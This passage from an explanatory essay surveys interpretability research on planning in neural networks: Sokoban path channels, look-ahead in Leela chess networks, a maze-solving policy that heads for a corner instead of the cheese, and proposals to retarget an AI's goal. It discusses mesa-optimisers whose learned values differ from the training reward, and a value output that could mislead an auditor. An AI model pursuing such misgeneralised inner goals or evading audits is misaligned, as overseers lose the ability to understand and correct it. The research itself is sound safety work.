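Specially built levels tested whether the network used extra time to extend its chains. In these levels, a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor. When the corridor was two squares long, the agent solved at least half the levels with no thinking steps. To solve at least half, it needed two thinking steps when the corridor was ten squares long and three when it was fourteen. These results fit the idea that a chain has to grow back along the whole corridor before it can affect the first push.

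The researchers then changed the agent's plans. They designed levels with a short and a long route, in which the agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activity at squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated this with random vectors of similar strength in place of the probe's weights.

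| What had to take the long route | Success with the probe's directions | Success with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| A box | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These figures are for the last layer. In the first layer, steering a box worked only 56.2% of the time, compared with 31.5% for random directions. For the agent's own route, the results with random directions also varied widely from one set to another, so the last-layer result for boxes is the clearer evidence.

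Another experiment came close to the test suggested earlier for the robot vacuum cleaner. It used 200 levels with corridors that the agent could block, and the agent solved none of them without thinking steps. Bush and colleagues edited the network's activity at the corridor's entrance so that it represented the agent stepping inside, which the agent could only do later. The edit was highly effective in the second layer, where changing this predicted later move led the agent to push the box out of the way first.

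Their evidence for the first and third conditions is therefore strong. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans came mainly from watching chains change, which suggests that it does but does not show how.

### Path channels

In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for that mechanism by going through the public network channel by channel. The network has 96 channels across three layers.

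| What the channels represent | Number |
|---|---|
| Where a box will move in one particular direction | 20 |
| Where the agent will move in one particular direction | 10 |
| Planned movements in two or more directions | 29 |
| The agent's next move | 8 |
| The positions of targets, and sometimes of boxes or the agent | 8 |
| Unknown | 21 |

The researchers call the 59 channels in the first three rows "path channels" because together they hold the plan. If a "box right" channel is highly active at a square, the plan is to push a box to the right from there.

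Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves about ten to fifty steps ahead. The network needs both because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. If the first box will move right from a square and the second will later move down from it, a long-term channel holds the downward move until the first box has passed, and then a short-term channel takes it over.

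To check that the plan is stored in these channels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the memory in some of them. They replaced the channels' activity with what the network computes when given the board for the first time. This removes what the channels have built up over earlier moves but keeps what they can compute at once.

| Channels without their memory | Fall in the share of levels solved |
|---|---|
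| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

Erasing 37 path channels did about four times as much damage as erasing the same number of other channels, so the path channels hold most of the plan. The other channels still matter somewhat, and they seem to contribute more on difficult levels.

On a sample of 10,000 moves, the researchers also edited channels directly to make the agent choose a different move. They compared the results with those of edits based on the probes from 2024.

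| What the researchers edited | Success using channels | Success using probes |
|---|---|---|
| Planned box movements | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Planned agent movements | 53.2% | 20.7% |

Editing the channels for the next move worked about 99% of the time. The score for planned agent movements is lower because those channels affect the choice only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the sample included moves when it was pushing one. For both kinds of movement, single channels gave better control than probes trained for the purpose. Researchers can therefore read much of this network's plan from individual channels.

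### One box and two routes

A small level shows how the network builds a plan. The level has one box, with a target below it and to the right. Pushing the box down and then right is exactly as good as pushing it right and then down.

The kernels that read the image start the plan. Near the box, they activate squares in the direction of travel, and near the target, they activate the squares from which a box would arrive. By the second tick, parts of both routes are visible, and the "box down" and "box right" channels are about equally active at the box's square.

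Plan-extension kernels then lengthen both routes. When "box right" is active at one square, a kernel activates the same channel one square to the right, because that is where the push would leave the box. Another kernel extends the route backwards from the target. Turning kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, for example from "box right" to "box down". They are weaker than the kernels that extend a route straight ahead, so the plan usually turns only where it cannot continue straight. Channels that mark targets and obstacles subtract activity at those squares, which stops a route from running past the target or into a wall.

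Taufeeque and colleagues describe these kernels as a transition model, since they encode where a box goes when the agent pushes it. The description is fair, but the model is narrow because it handles each box separately and never predicts the whole board. The conference version, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026), is named after the two main findings.

The box cannot go both ways, so the network must select one direction. At each square, the short-term channel for one direction strengthens itself and suppresses the channels for the others. In a simplified version of this winner-takes-all step with two channels, each channel's new activity might be 1.5 times its old activity, minus half of the other channel's old activity. If "down" starts at 0.52 and "right" at 0.48, the next values are 0.54 and 0.46, then 0.58 and 0.42, then 0.66 and 0.34. The gap doubles with each update,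 and "right" falls below zero on the fifth.

In the real network, the network settles on "down" before the agent's second move because "down" strengthens itself slightly more than "right" does. When the researchers set the kernels connecting the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active and the network could not settle on one.

The rest of the mechanism carries out the plan. To push a box down, the agent has to stand above it, so an "agent down" channel copies the "box down" route one square higher. Other channels pick out the planned move at the agent's current square and spread it over the whole board, where the final network reads it. After the move, the new image of the board cancels the part of the plan that the agent has completed.

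### Backing out of a dead end

Routes do not always reach their goal on the first attempt. In a level of 20 by 20 squares, a route growing backwards from the target comes to a fork where it can go straight or turn. It goes straight because the straight kernels are stronger. It then reaches a wall, turns, and runs into a second wall.

At the second wall the activity becomes strongly negative. The plan-extension kernels spread this negative activity along the route just as they spread positive activity, weakening the route all the way back to the fork. The other branch then becomes stronger, and the network backtracks by extending that branch until it meets the route growing from the box.

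To test the explanation, Taufeeque and colleagues made the activity at the second wall positive. The network stopped backtracking, and its planned route went through the wall. They repeated the change in 512 levels, wherever part of a plan was about to fade next to a square with negative activity. The change prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The winner-takes-all step also produces negative activity in the short-term channels, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

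Activity in a path channel therefore partly serves as a value estimate. It rises when a route connects and falls when the route fails, and the network follows the route with the highest activity. It resembles Q(s, a) in form, with one number for each square and direction. But it does not predict an amount of reward, and the researchers showed that it does not measure a route's length either.

They set up a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares from a box to its target, and filled in each route except its last two squares. The network completed both routes and chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The network selects whichever route connects first and most strongly. In ordinary play that is usually the shortest route, because each layer can extend a route by only one square at a time.

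### Making the plan reach further

The final network accepts only 10-by-10 boards, but the layers before it apply the same kernels everywhere and could handle a board of any size. In their earlier study, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the final network with a much simpler readout, and the agent solved 59 of 480 levels that were larger in both dimensions. One of the solved levels needed 128 thinking steps.

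The network failed on other levels that looked simple. It could solve the level with the dead end at 20 by 20 squares, but not at 30 by 30 or 40 by 40, because activity in the path channels faded as a route grew. Beyond 10 to 15 squares, too little activity remained to extend the route. Training had never required the network to extend routes further than that.

When the researchers multiplied the weights of the kernels that maintain the memory by 1.2, the network solved the 40 by 40 level. The largest zigzag levels it could solve also grew from 15 to 25 squares on a side. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on the 40 by 40 level got stuck in a loop, and activity elsewhere on the board changed chaotically.

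A rough calculation suggests why the factor matters so much. Suppose each square has 0.8 times the activity of the one before. After 15 squares, 3.5% remains. Multiplying the 0.8 by 1.2 gives 0.96, which leaves 54% after 15 squares. Multiplying it by 1.4 gives 1.12, so activity grows along every route, including the wrong ones. The real network limits its activity and adds many influences together, so these numbers are only illustrative.

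Researchers understand few trained networks well enough to diagnose and repair a failure this way. The repair's success is good evidence that the explanation of how plans grow is correct.

### Whether the network has modules

The stage that turns the plan into a move comes closest to passing the four tests for a module. Its role is clear, and editing its channels changes the next move almost every time. It outputs little more than one of four directions. It can also be replaced, since a readout with 135 weights matched the original final network of about 800,000 weights on 77.9% of moves.

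Path channels pass the first test, because anyone can check their contents against what the agent later does. They fail the second because the number in a "box right" channel both indicates that the plan includes a push to the right and determines how well that push competes with others, so raising it affects both. MuZero's search tree can keep a bad move and give it a low value, but in this network a route that loses its value also disappears from the plan.

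The plan-extension kernels also have more than one role. They predict where a box will go and carry the negative activity that removes failed routes. The factor of 1.4 shows the danger of adjusting them for one purpose, since it strengthened plan extension but left the network unable to backtrack. That change also affected other kernels, so it does not prove that the extension kernels alone were responsible. On the remaining tests, no one has moved these kernels into another system, and their interface with the plan is not narrow, because they read and write it at every square.

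The path channels show where the agent is likely to push each box up to 50 moves ahead, and editing them can change a box's route. But the rest of the network continues to plan. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that they could not make the agent push a box against a wall where it would obviously get stuck. In a nearly empty level, the agent followed their edits for the first four moves of a winding route, then switched to a simpler route as soon as the edits stopped.

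It would be harder to change the network's preferences without changing what it treats as possible. If an engineer wanted the agent to keep boxes off a freshly painted part of the floor unless there was no other way, negative activity on those squares would discourage routes across them. But the network also marks walls with negative activity, so it would probably treat the paint as a wall and fail levels that could only be solved by crossing it. Replacing the goal would also be awkward, because targets affect the plan in at least two ways. Some kernels start routes from them, and other channels use them to stop routes.

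### A learned optimiser

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term mesa-optimiser for a system that training has turned into an optimiser. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues about the Sokoban work, explains the concern behind the term. Training optimises the network to earn reward. If the resulting network searches for plans that serve some goal, that inner goal may differ from the reward, and the network could then competently pursue the inner goal when the two conflict.

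Nobody had an example when Hubinger and colleagues wrote. Taufeeque and colleagues say that the Sokoban network is one, that they can point to both its planning process and its learned values, and that those values differ from the training reward. For this copy of the network, the training reward fell by 0.1 with each step, so a shorter solution always received more reward. The path channels contain no such penalty, which is why the network could choose a path of 13 squares over one of 7.

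The difference is harmless here, and exposing it took an artificial starting state, but it could mislead someone auditing such a network. The final network outputs an estimate of future reward, which is used in training but which the agent ignores when it moves. This estimate reflects the length of the plan, probably because the network counts the active squares in its path channels. An auditor who relied on it would conclude that the agent prefers short routes, although the values the network uses to choose between routes do not measure length.

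Whether the network counts as an optimiser depends on how strictly the term is defined. The slides define optimisation as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion. The network qualifies under this definition because it compares routes and drops the worse ones. However, its criterion follows from how routes start, grow, fail and compete, and is not stored anywhere as a goal that could be read or replaced. The slides describe the network only as having "sort of a value function".

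The earlier post *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, from the same line of research, describes a small network that can connect any two points in a maze. It calls the network "technically a learned optimizer", but says its range of possible goals is too limited to reveal much about more capable networks. The Sokoban network is a more complex case because it has to coordinate several boxes and avoid irreversible mistakes, but it can still only aim to join boxes to targets.

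### What remains unexplained

Besides the 21 unlabelled channels, some of the network's behaviour is still unexplained. The agent sometimes moves one box part of the way, turns to another, and then comes back to the first, which saves walking. Taufeeque and colleagues do not know how it decides when to switch. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can also change the plan it chooses for no apparent reason.

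The same structure appears reliably in networks of this design. Four more networks, each trained from a different random start, also developed path channels, plan-extension kernels and a winner-takes-all step. In the original network, the winner-takes-all step emerged within the first 1% of training.

However, the design suits the puzzle unusually well. The network's memory is a map of the board, and Sokoban has obvious places to start a plan from both ends. A network without such a map, or one trained on a task without such clear endpoints, might learn a different method. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a Sokoban-playing network of another design, and did a preliminary study of a DRC agent that plays a simplified Pac-Man. Both studies rely on probes and related tests, and no one has traced either network's kernels in the same detail.

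## A chess network that looks ahead

Unlike Sokoban, chess has an opponent, and its pieces have no fixed destination. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, normally plays using a neural network whose policy and value outputs guide an external tree search, as in MuZero. To find out whether the network itself looks ahead, researchers removed the search and studied the move the policy chose after a single pass through the network.

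The developers trained the policy to match how often a search guided by an earlier network visited each move. This training scored only the network's output, so the network could have learned to look ahead or to recognise the kinds of move that usually do well in a search.

The network is a transformer, the design behind most language models. It has a separate block of activity for each of the 64 squares, much as a language model has one for each word or part of a word. In each of its 15 layers, 24 attention heads copy information between squares. Each head uses 4,096 weights, one for every pairing of a sending and a receiving square, and recomputes them for each board position. A move's final score depends only on the activity at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands.

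### The square of a future move

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) counts each player's turn as one move, so the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. In one of the paper's puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook checkmates on h4. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move that follows.

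The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, each with a single winning line. They discarded those in which a much smaller network gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%, since quick judgement might be enough to solve them. Of the rest, they kept those in which Leela gave each correct move at least 50% and the opponent's reply was fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

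For each puzzle, the researchers spoiled the winning move with a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn. They selected changes that had a large effect on Leela's choice but little effect on the smaller network's. They then patched Leela's activity from the changed board into its run on the original, one square and one layer at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The average reduction was only 0.55 for the most sensitive other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the square where the first move lands.

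One attention head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting the single weight for this connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

Jenner and colleagues also found 78 heads whose weights follow the moves of knights, bishops or rooks. In puzzles with lines longer than three moves, they blocked the information that the heads for the relevant piece carried from the square where the third move lands. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, which suggests that the network uses these heads to work out what the piece could do after the third move. A probe predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

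The selection favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47% before selection, the opponent replied by moving to the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece there. The effects were generally weaker in the remaining puzzles, where the special connection in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other weights combined.

### Longer lines and alternative lines

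In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) sorted puzzles by where successive moves land, giving each new square the next number. The knight sacrifice is a 112 puzzle, because the first two moves land on g6 and the third on h4. If all three moves land on different squares, the puzzle is a 123. An M in front means the line ends in checkmate, and an N means it does not.

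Different heads turned out to matter for different patterns.

| Head | Where it matters most |
|---|---|
| L12H12 | 112 and many longer lines, especially those ending in checkmate |
| L12H17 | Some five-move lines, such as 11231, especially those without checkmate |
| L13H3 | Some five-move lines, such as 11223 and 11233, but less than L12H12 |

In 122 and 123 puzzles, patching any single head had little effect.

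The fifth move's landing square strongly influenced the first move in 11223 puzzles but barely influenced it in 11233 puzzles. To explain this, Cruz suggests that a later move by the player has most influence when the two moves before it shared a different landing square, as in the last three digits of 11223, and least when it lands where the opponent has just moved, as in 11233. This rule also fits the third move and, less well, the seventh. L12H12 roughly follows it too. It carries information from the fifth move back to the first in 11223 puzzles, but it does not behave as expected in 12334 or 12344 puzzles.

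The seventh move, which is the player's fourth, seems to be close to the limit of how far the network looks ahead. Patching that move's square had a small effect, and a probe predicted the move only slightly better than the same probe did on a random network. Probes could also predict the opponent's moves, but patching the squares of those moves had no significant direct effect when they differed from the squares of the player's moves. This is odd if the network is planning, because a plan should depend on how the opponent replies. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may have been too obvious to matter.

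Cruz then tested whether the network considers more than one line of play, using puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and was confident about how each line would continue. The first and third moves of the two lines also had to land on four different squares, and the main line could not end in checkmate. Only about 600 of four million puzzles met these conditions. Patching the third move's square in one line often raised the odds of the first move in the other, as expected if the network compares where the two lines lead. But the effects were small, and some groups contained only a few dozen puzzles.

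### Parts that specialise by position

No one has found separate modules like MuZero's inside Leela's policy network. The attention head L12H12 passes information about a later move to the square of an earlier one, but mainly for certain patterns of squares, and other heads seem to do something similar for other patterns. Nobody knows whether this information means "the rook can go here", "this line is good" or both.

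The attention heads that follow piece movements are the closest thing to a world model. They reflect where pieces can go, but Jenner and colleagues think they probably also serve simpler purposes, and no one has isolated a part that predicts the whole board after a move. No one has isolated a goal either. The value output is a weak candidate because it shares the main body of the network with the policy.

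A newer Leela network also seems to process different moves largely separately. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) decomposed its activity into thousands of features, only a small share of which are active on any one square. For the two most probable moves in a position, they listed the 100 features with the most influence on each. On average, only 7% of the features on either list appeared on both, or 14% when both moves started from the same square. Many features represent tactical situations, such as a square where the queen could give checkmate. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) found features for forks and pins in a network of similar design that predicts human moves. Such a feature can both describe the position and favour a move, which would make it a multi-role component.

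Lin and colleagues also studied a position in which the network gave a pawn capture a probability of 36% and an immediate checkmate only 29%. When they removed the feature that marks the player's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, the probability of checkmate rose to 91%. They traced the original preference to an overemphasis on defence. An engineer could make the network less defensive here by editing this feature, but the edit would also remove the network's record of where a pawn stands.

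### Correct moves that the last layers reject

Even if the network looks ahead correctly, it may not play the move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) connected the policy output to each layer of Jenner and colleagues' network in turn, to see which move the network would have chosen at that stage. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. They selected difficult puzzles in much the same way as Jenner and colleagues, which gave them 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved.

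The network still showed signs of look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles. The third move's square mattered, cutting the same connection in L12H12 reduced the odds of the correct move, and a probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The correct move was a sacrifice in 87% of cases, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. When the researchers ran the training search on these positions, it gave the correct move 93% of its visits on average, so the training method did not cause the errors.

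To test whether caution was responsible, the researchers shifted the activity in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 72% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously missed, but no longer solved 129 others. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change must do more than stop the last layers from rejecting moves already found.

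Reducing caution might still make the network play worse, because puzzles reward sacrifices far more often than ordinary games do. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (*Beyond Search-Imitation*, 2026) trained a newer Leela network on puzzles alone. Its score on a large set of test puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but it lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original network and won 169. When the researchers instead trained the original network by self-play, while keeping it close to its original preferences, its puzzle score rose to about 94.8% and its play became, if anything, slightly stronger.

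### Look-ahead or stored patterns

Leela may instead have learned many tactical patterns that include the moves that follow. If it had stored "knight sacrifice on g6, then rook to h4" as one unit, the rook's landing square would affect the choice of the knight move, and a probe would find the rook move in the network's activity. L12H12 might only check that both halves of the pattern were present. The patching and probing results on three-move puzzles fit this explanation nearly as well as they fit look-ahead, and Cruz acknowledges being unable to tell planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

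The best evidence that the network is not simply a store of patterns is that L12H12 treats the third, fourth and fifth moves much as it treats the first three. A network that stored each combination separately would not need to reuse one mechanism for later moves. The experiments on piece movements and alternative lines also support look-ahead. But the mechanisms depend heavily on which squares coincide and whether checkmate is near, whereas a general search procedure would apply to every position. In some positions that Cruz constructed with two ways to force checkmate, the network chose neither.

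Miłosz and colleagues report that the newer network solves 99.9% of puzzles with checkmate in one move but only 58% of those that take five of the player's own moves. This drop doesn't show whether the network looks ahead or relies on stored patterns. A network with a fixed number of layers could run out of steps for looking ahead, but long patterns would also be rarer in training and harder to store.

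A stronger test would be to write a different future move into the network and see whether the network chose a first move that led to it. Bush and colleagues ran a similar test in Sokoban. Most of the chess experiments instead removed information or replaced it with activity from a board where the correct move failed. Lin and colleagues did insert a false fact about the present position, that an enemy rook defended the square where the queen would give checkmate. The probability of the checkmating move fell from 29% to 9%. This is a sensible response to the false fact, but it does not show that the network can follow a new line of play.

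The two explanations also overlap. The Sokoban network's kernels are learned patterns too, and they produce plans because the network can chain them into routes it has never seen. Leela appears to do some chaining, but nobody has traced how it joins the moves or compares the results. There is good evidence that Leela represents future moves and uses them to choose its next move, but much weaker evidence that it evaluates alternative lines by their consequences, which planning in the narrower sense requires.

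### A transformer that imitates a search engine

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tried to store the results of search in a network. They took the positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, search for 50 milliseconds on every legal move, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. They trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict these estimates from the position and the move. To play, the program scores each legal move and picks the best, so it acts on stored Q values without a search outside the network.

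| Program | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, policy only | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, with 400 simulations per move | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, as used for training | 2,711 | 99.8% |

Few of the puzzle positions had appeared in training, so the network had not simply memorised the answers. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Ruoss and colleagues call this grandmaster level, but Miłosz and colleagues avoid that label because ratings on such sites tend to be high and nobody has tested these networks in slow games. The same transformer was rated only 2,299 against other programs on Lichess.

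Some of the program's failures come from judging each position afresh. It receives almost no history of the game, so it cannot tell when it is about to repeat a position for the third time, which allows a draw. It can also fail to finish a winning game. Training gave every forced checkmate a score of 100%, so checkmate in three moves scored the same as checkmate in five, and the program could keep switching between winning lines. The researchers added a check for repetition and let Stockfish choose the move when the program's top five moves all looked winning, so the results include some help from Stockfish's search. The program also made occasional tactical mistakes, which other programs may have exploited more often than people did.

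Monroe and colleagues' newer Leela network reached 2,374 with a single pass, using less than 2% of the computation. It reached 2,466 when its value output scored the position after every legal move, which amounts to looking one move ahead with the real rules.

Jenner and colleagues point out that Ruoss and colleagues' transformer resembles Leela in design and strength, and may have learned to look ahead internally even though it uses no outside search. If it has, its training stored a way of looking ahead as well as judgements about moves.

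Testing such a network on unfamiliar positions gives some idea of what it has learned. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer of the same size to copy Stockfish's preferred move. It was a much weaker player, but it made legal moves about 97% of the time on boards with more pieces of one kind than any board in its training. Its strategy transferred less well than its ability to make legal moves. In ordinary chess it finished ahead of Stockfish at difficulty level 2, but in Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces, it fell behind level 1. It came last in Horde, a variant in which Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces instead of by checkmate.

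## A maze-solving network and the proposal to replace an AI's goal

Nobody has isolated a replaceable goal in the Sokoban or chess networks. Some AI safety researchers hope that more capable systems will contain one, because an engineer could then overwrite it. The best-known plan for this comes from John Wentworth's post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), subtitled "Just Retarget the Search".

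The proposal assumes that training gives a capable AI a general search process, which takes in a goal and returns a plan for reaching it, and that the goal is stored in an identifiable place. It also assumes that the AI has its own concept of whatever its developers want it to pursue, such as "what the user intends". Wentworth bases this second assumption on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that different minds learning about the same world tend to arrive at the same concepts. An engineer with good enough interpretability tools would find the concept and the search process, then write the concept in as the goal.

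If replacing the goal worked, it would no longer matter that a network can learn a different goal from the one its training rewarded, but developers would still have to decide which goal to write in. Wentworth would not trust the method on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent update post* points out that finding where the network stores its goal solves only half of the technical problem, because the engineer must also know how the network encodes the new goal.

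### Why training might produce a general search

In a follow-up post, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), Wentworth argues that efficient search builds a plan in parts. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store first looks for a free hour, then picks a shop near where they will be then, and leaves the exact route for later. Someone driving from Los Angeles to Seattle breaks the journey into smaller problems, such as how to get from Los Angeles to Sacramento. Many readers had taken "search" to mean listing complete plans and discarding the bad ones, which is far too slow for hard problems.

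Efficient search also needs heuristics, or rules of thumb about where to look first. If every goal needed its own heuristics, a search process would be useless for a new goal until it had learned new ones. Wentworth replies that a planner can generate heuristics by temporarily ignoring some of the constraints. In a maze without walls, the shortest route to a target three squares right and four squares up would be a straight line of length 5. In the real maze, the planner can first explore the squares that reduce this distance. If the target moves, only the coordinates in the calculation change, so the heuristic suits mazes in general, whatever the target.

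The post then argues that training should favour such a process. Training tends to find compact solutions, and if an AI faces many kinds of problem, one general planner takes up less space than many specialised ones. Breaking a problem into smaller ones also requires a search that can accept a new goal for each. The argument is plausible for systems with varied training, but it gives no reason to expect a retargetable search in a network that has only had one goal. A more basic difficulty, raised in *Searching for Search*, is that researchers lack a clear idea of what counts as search in a neural network, so they may not recognise it.

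### Cheese near one corner

The network that became the standard test case for editing goals plays a game in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained it, and *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines what it learned. The network has 3.5 million weights in 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same kernels at every position, like those of the Sokoban network. It receives a picture of the whole maze and either moves the mouse in one of four directions or keeps it still. Its training was model-free, with a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese.

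During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 by 5 squares at the top right, so going to the cheese and going to the top right earned nearly the same reward. When the researchers later put the cheese elsewhere, the network took the mouse to the cheese in some mazes, and in others took it past the turning to the cheese and towards the top-right corner. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

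Mini and colleagues looked at 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverged at some square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model predicted its choice 82.4% of the time from three distances: the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, the straight-line distance between them, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when any of these distances was shorter. Straight-line distance mattered even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps, although it doesn't affect how soon the mouse can reach the cheese. So the network has at least two tendencies, and the layout of the maze influences which one it follows, rather than a single goal that an engineer could read out.

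More varied training is the obvious remedy. Langosco and colleagues also trained networks with the cheese placed in regions of different sizes, and the two networks trained on the smallest regions never sought cheese outside the top right. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a similar maze to study how the choice of training levels can prevent the problem. Retargeting is meant for cases where training has already produced the wrong goal.

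### Eleven channels that track the cheese

About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 numbers laid over the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at these grids and found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. They tested these channels by replacing their activity with activity from a different maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

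The channels therefore carry the location of the cheese, and later computation uses it. The 11% shows they also carry something else. In a separate test on 30 mazes, replacing the activity of the 11 channels altered the network's move probabilities more than replacing that of 11 random channels, even when the cheese was in the same place. Mini and colleagues suspect this is partly because they had picked unusually influential channels.

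They then tried to redirect the mouse by setting a single number in channel 55, at the position of their chosen target, to 5.5. Although this changed only one of 32,768 numbers, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the target. To measure how well this worked across the maze, they removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each square in turn, and calculated the average probability (a geometric mean) that the mouse would take each step of the direct route.

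| Edit | Average probability per step |
|---|---|
| One number in channel 55 | 0.647 |
| One number in each of the 11 channels | 0.695 |

These figures are for mazes of 13 by 13 squares. At 0.647 per step, the mouse would follow a ten-step route without deviating only 1.3% of the time, and at 0.695 only 2.6%, though it could still arrive after a pause or a wrong turn. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit.

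The researchers' original post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, reports that changing one number reliably steers the mouse to targets in the upper right but works less well elsewhere. The further a target lay from the route to the top-right corner, the less likely the mouse was to go to it. When the researchers copied in activity from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right.

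Mini and colleagues also subtracted a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze. This made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding the vector did not make it more likely to do so. Adding a similar vector for the corner strengthened the mouse's tendency to go there, but subtracting it did not weaken that tendency.

### Why extra copies make control partial

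If a network stores a goal in one place, overwriting it there is enough to replace it. In the maze network, 11 channels hold the location of the cheese, but real cheese works better than overwriting those channels, which suggests that other parts hold the location too. Suppose that 16 parts each pull the mouse equally strongly towards the location they hold. If 11 are overwritten, they pull towards the new target, but the other five still pull towards the real cheese. If there is no cheese in the maze, those five exert no pull, so the new target attracts the mouse less than cheese would.

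A stronger edit cannot fully make up for the copies it misses. The researchers had already tuned the size of their edits for the best results, and editing more channels worked better than making a larger change to one. The mouse is also hard to send anywhere other than the corner because these edits do not remove its tendency to go there.

The 11 channels also may not hold a goal at all. Subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese. In the earlier example of the junction with two rooms, this would be like changing the agent's record of which room holds the reward, without changing what it finds rewarding. An engineer who wanted the mouse to collect a gem could work out where the gem was and write that position into the channels before every move. But the engineer would then be doing part of the agent's job, and the network's goal would still be cheese. Mini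 and colleagues showed that changing a few numbers can redirect a trained policy, but they did not find a general search process or give one a new goal.

### Retargeting experiments in 2025 and 2026

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) describes a more direct test of Wentworth's idea. The agent is a transformer with about 5 million weights, trained with a model-free method to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game based on Minecraft. The researcher chose Craftax because it seemed likely to encourage general planning. The game rewards many achievements, most of which require others first, and all of which use the same skills of moving, fighting and gathering.

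Probes on the agent's internal activity could predict which item it would collect or make next, but probes on the raw observation did just as well, so this result gave no evidence that the agent represents goals internally. Adding the probes' directions to the agent's activity did not change what it pursued.

Changing the agent's weights worked better. The researcher trained each copy of the agent further on one new reward, such as killing cows or making torches, while keeping the changes to its weights small. Copying only the 500 to 50,000 most-changed weights back into the original agent was enough for it to match the retrained copy. When the original was given the weights for two goals at once, it mostly pursued both.

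These sets of weights behave somewhat like modules, but not the kind Wentworth had in mind. Each one came from extra training on the new goal, so there was no common slot where an engineer could write an arbitrary goal. The post concludes that the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals and no long-range planning that could be retargeted. A larger agent might be different, but in this one a varied game did not produce the general search we would expect from Wentworth's argument.

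Networks that receive a goal as an input are easier to redirect. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, studied a transformer trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan. Given a starting point, a destination and the turns so far, it predicts the next turn. It has an internal map of intersections and the streets between them. A separate two-dimensional "goal compass" in its activity represents the direction from the taxi to the destination.

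When the researchers reset the compass before every move, the taxi travelled in the chosen direction, with a median error of 18 degrees over 12 moves. Removing the compass cut the share of long trips that reached their destination from 94% to 23%, yet over 99% of moves remained legal. Removing a random plane of the same size had almost no effect. The compass therefore comes close to passing the tests for a module. It has a clear role, removing it does little harm to the use of the map, and it is only two numbers.

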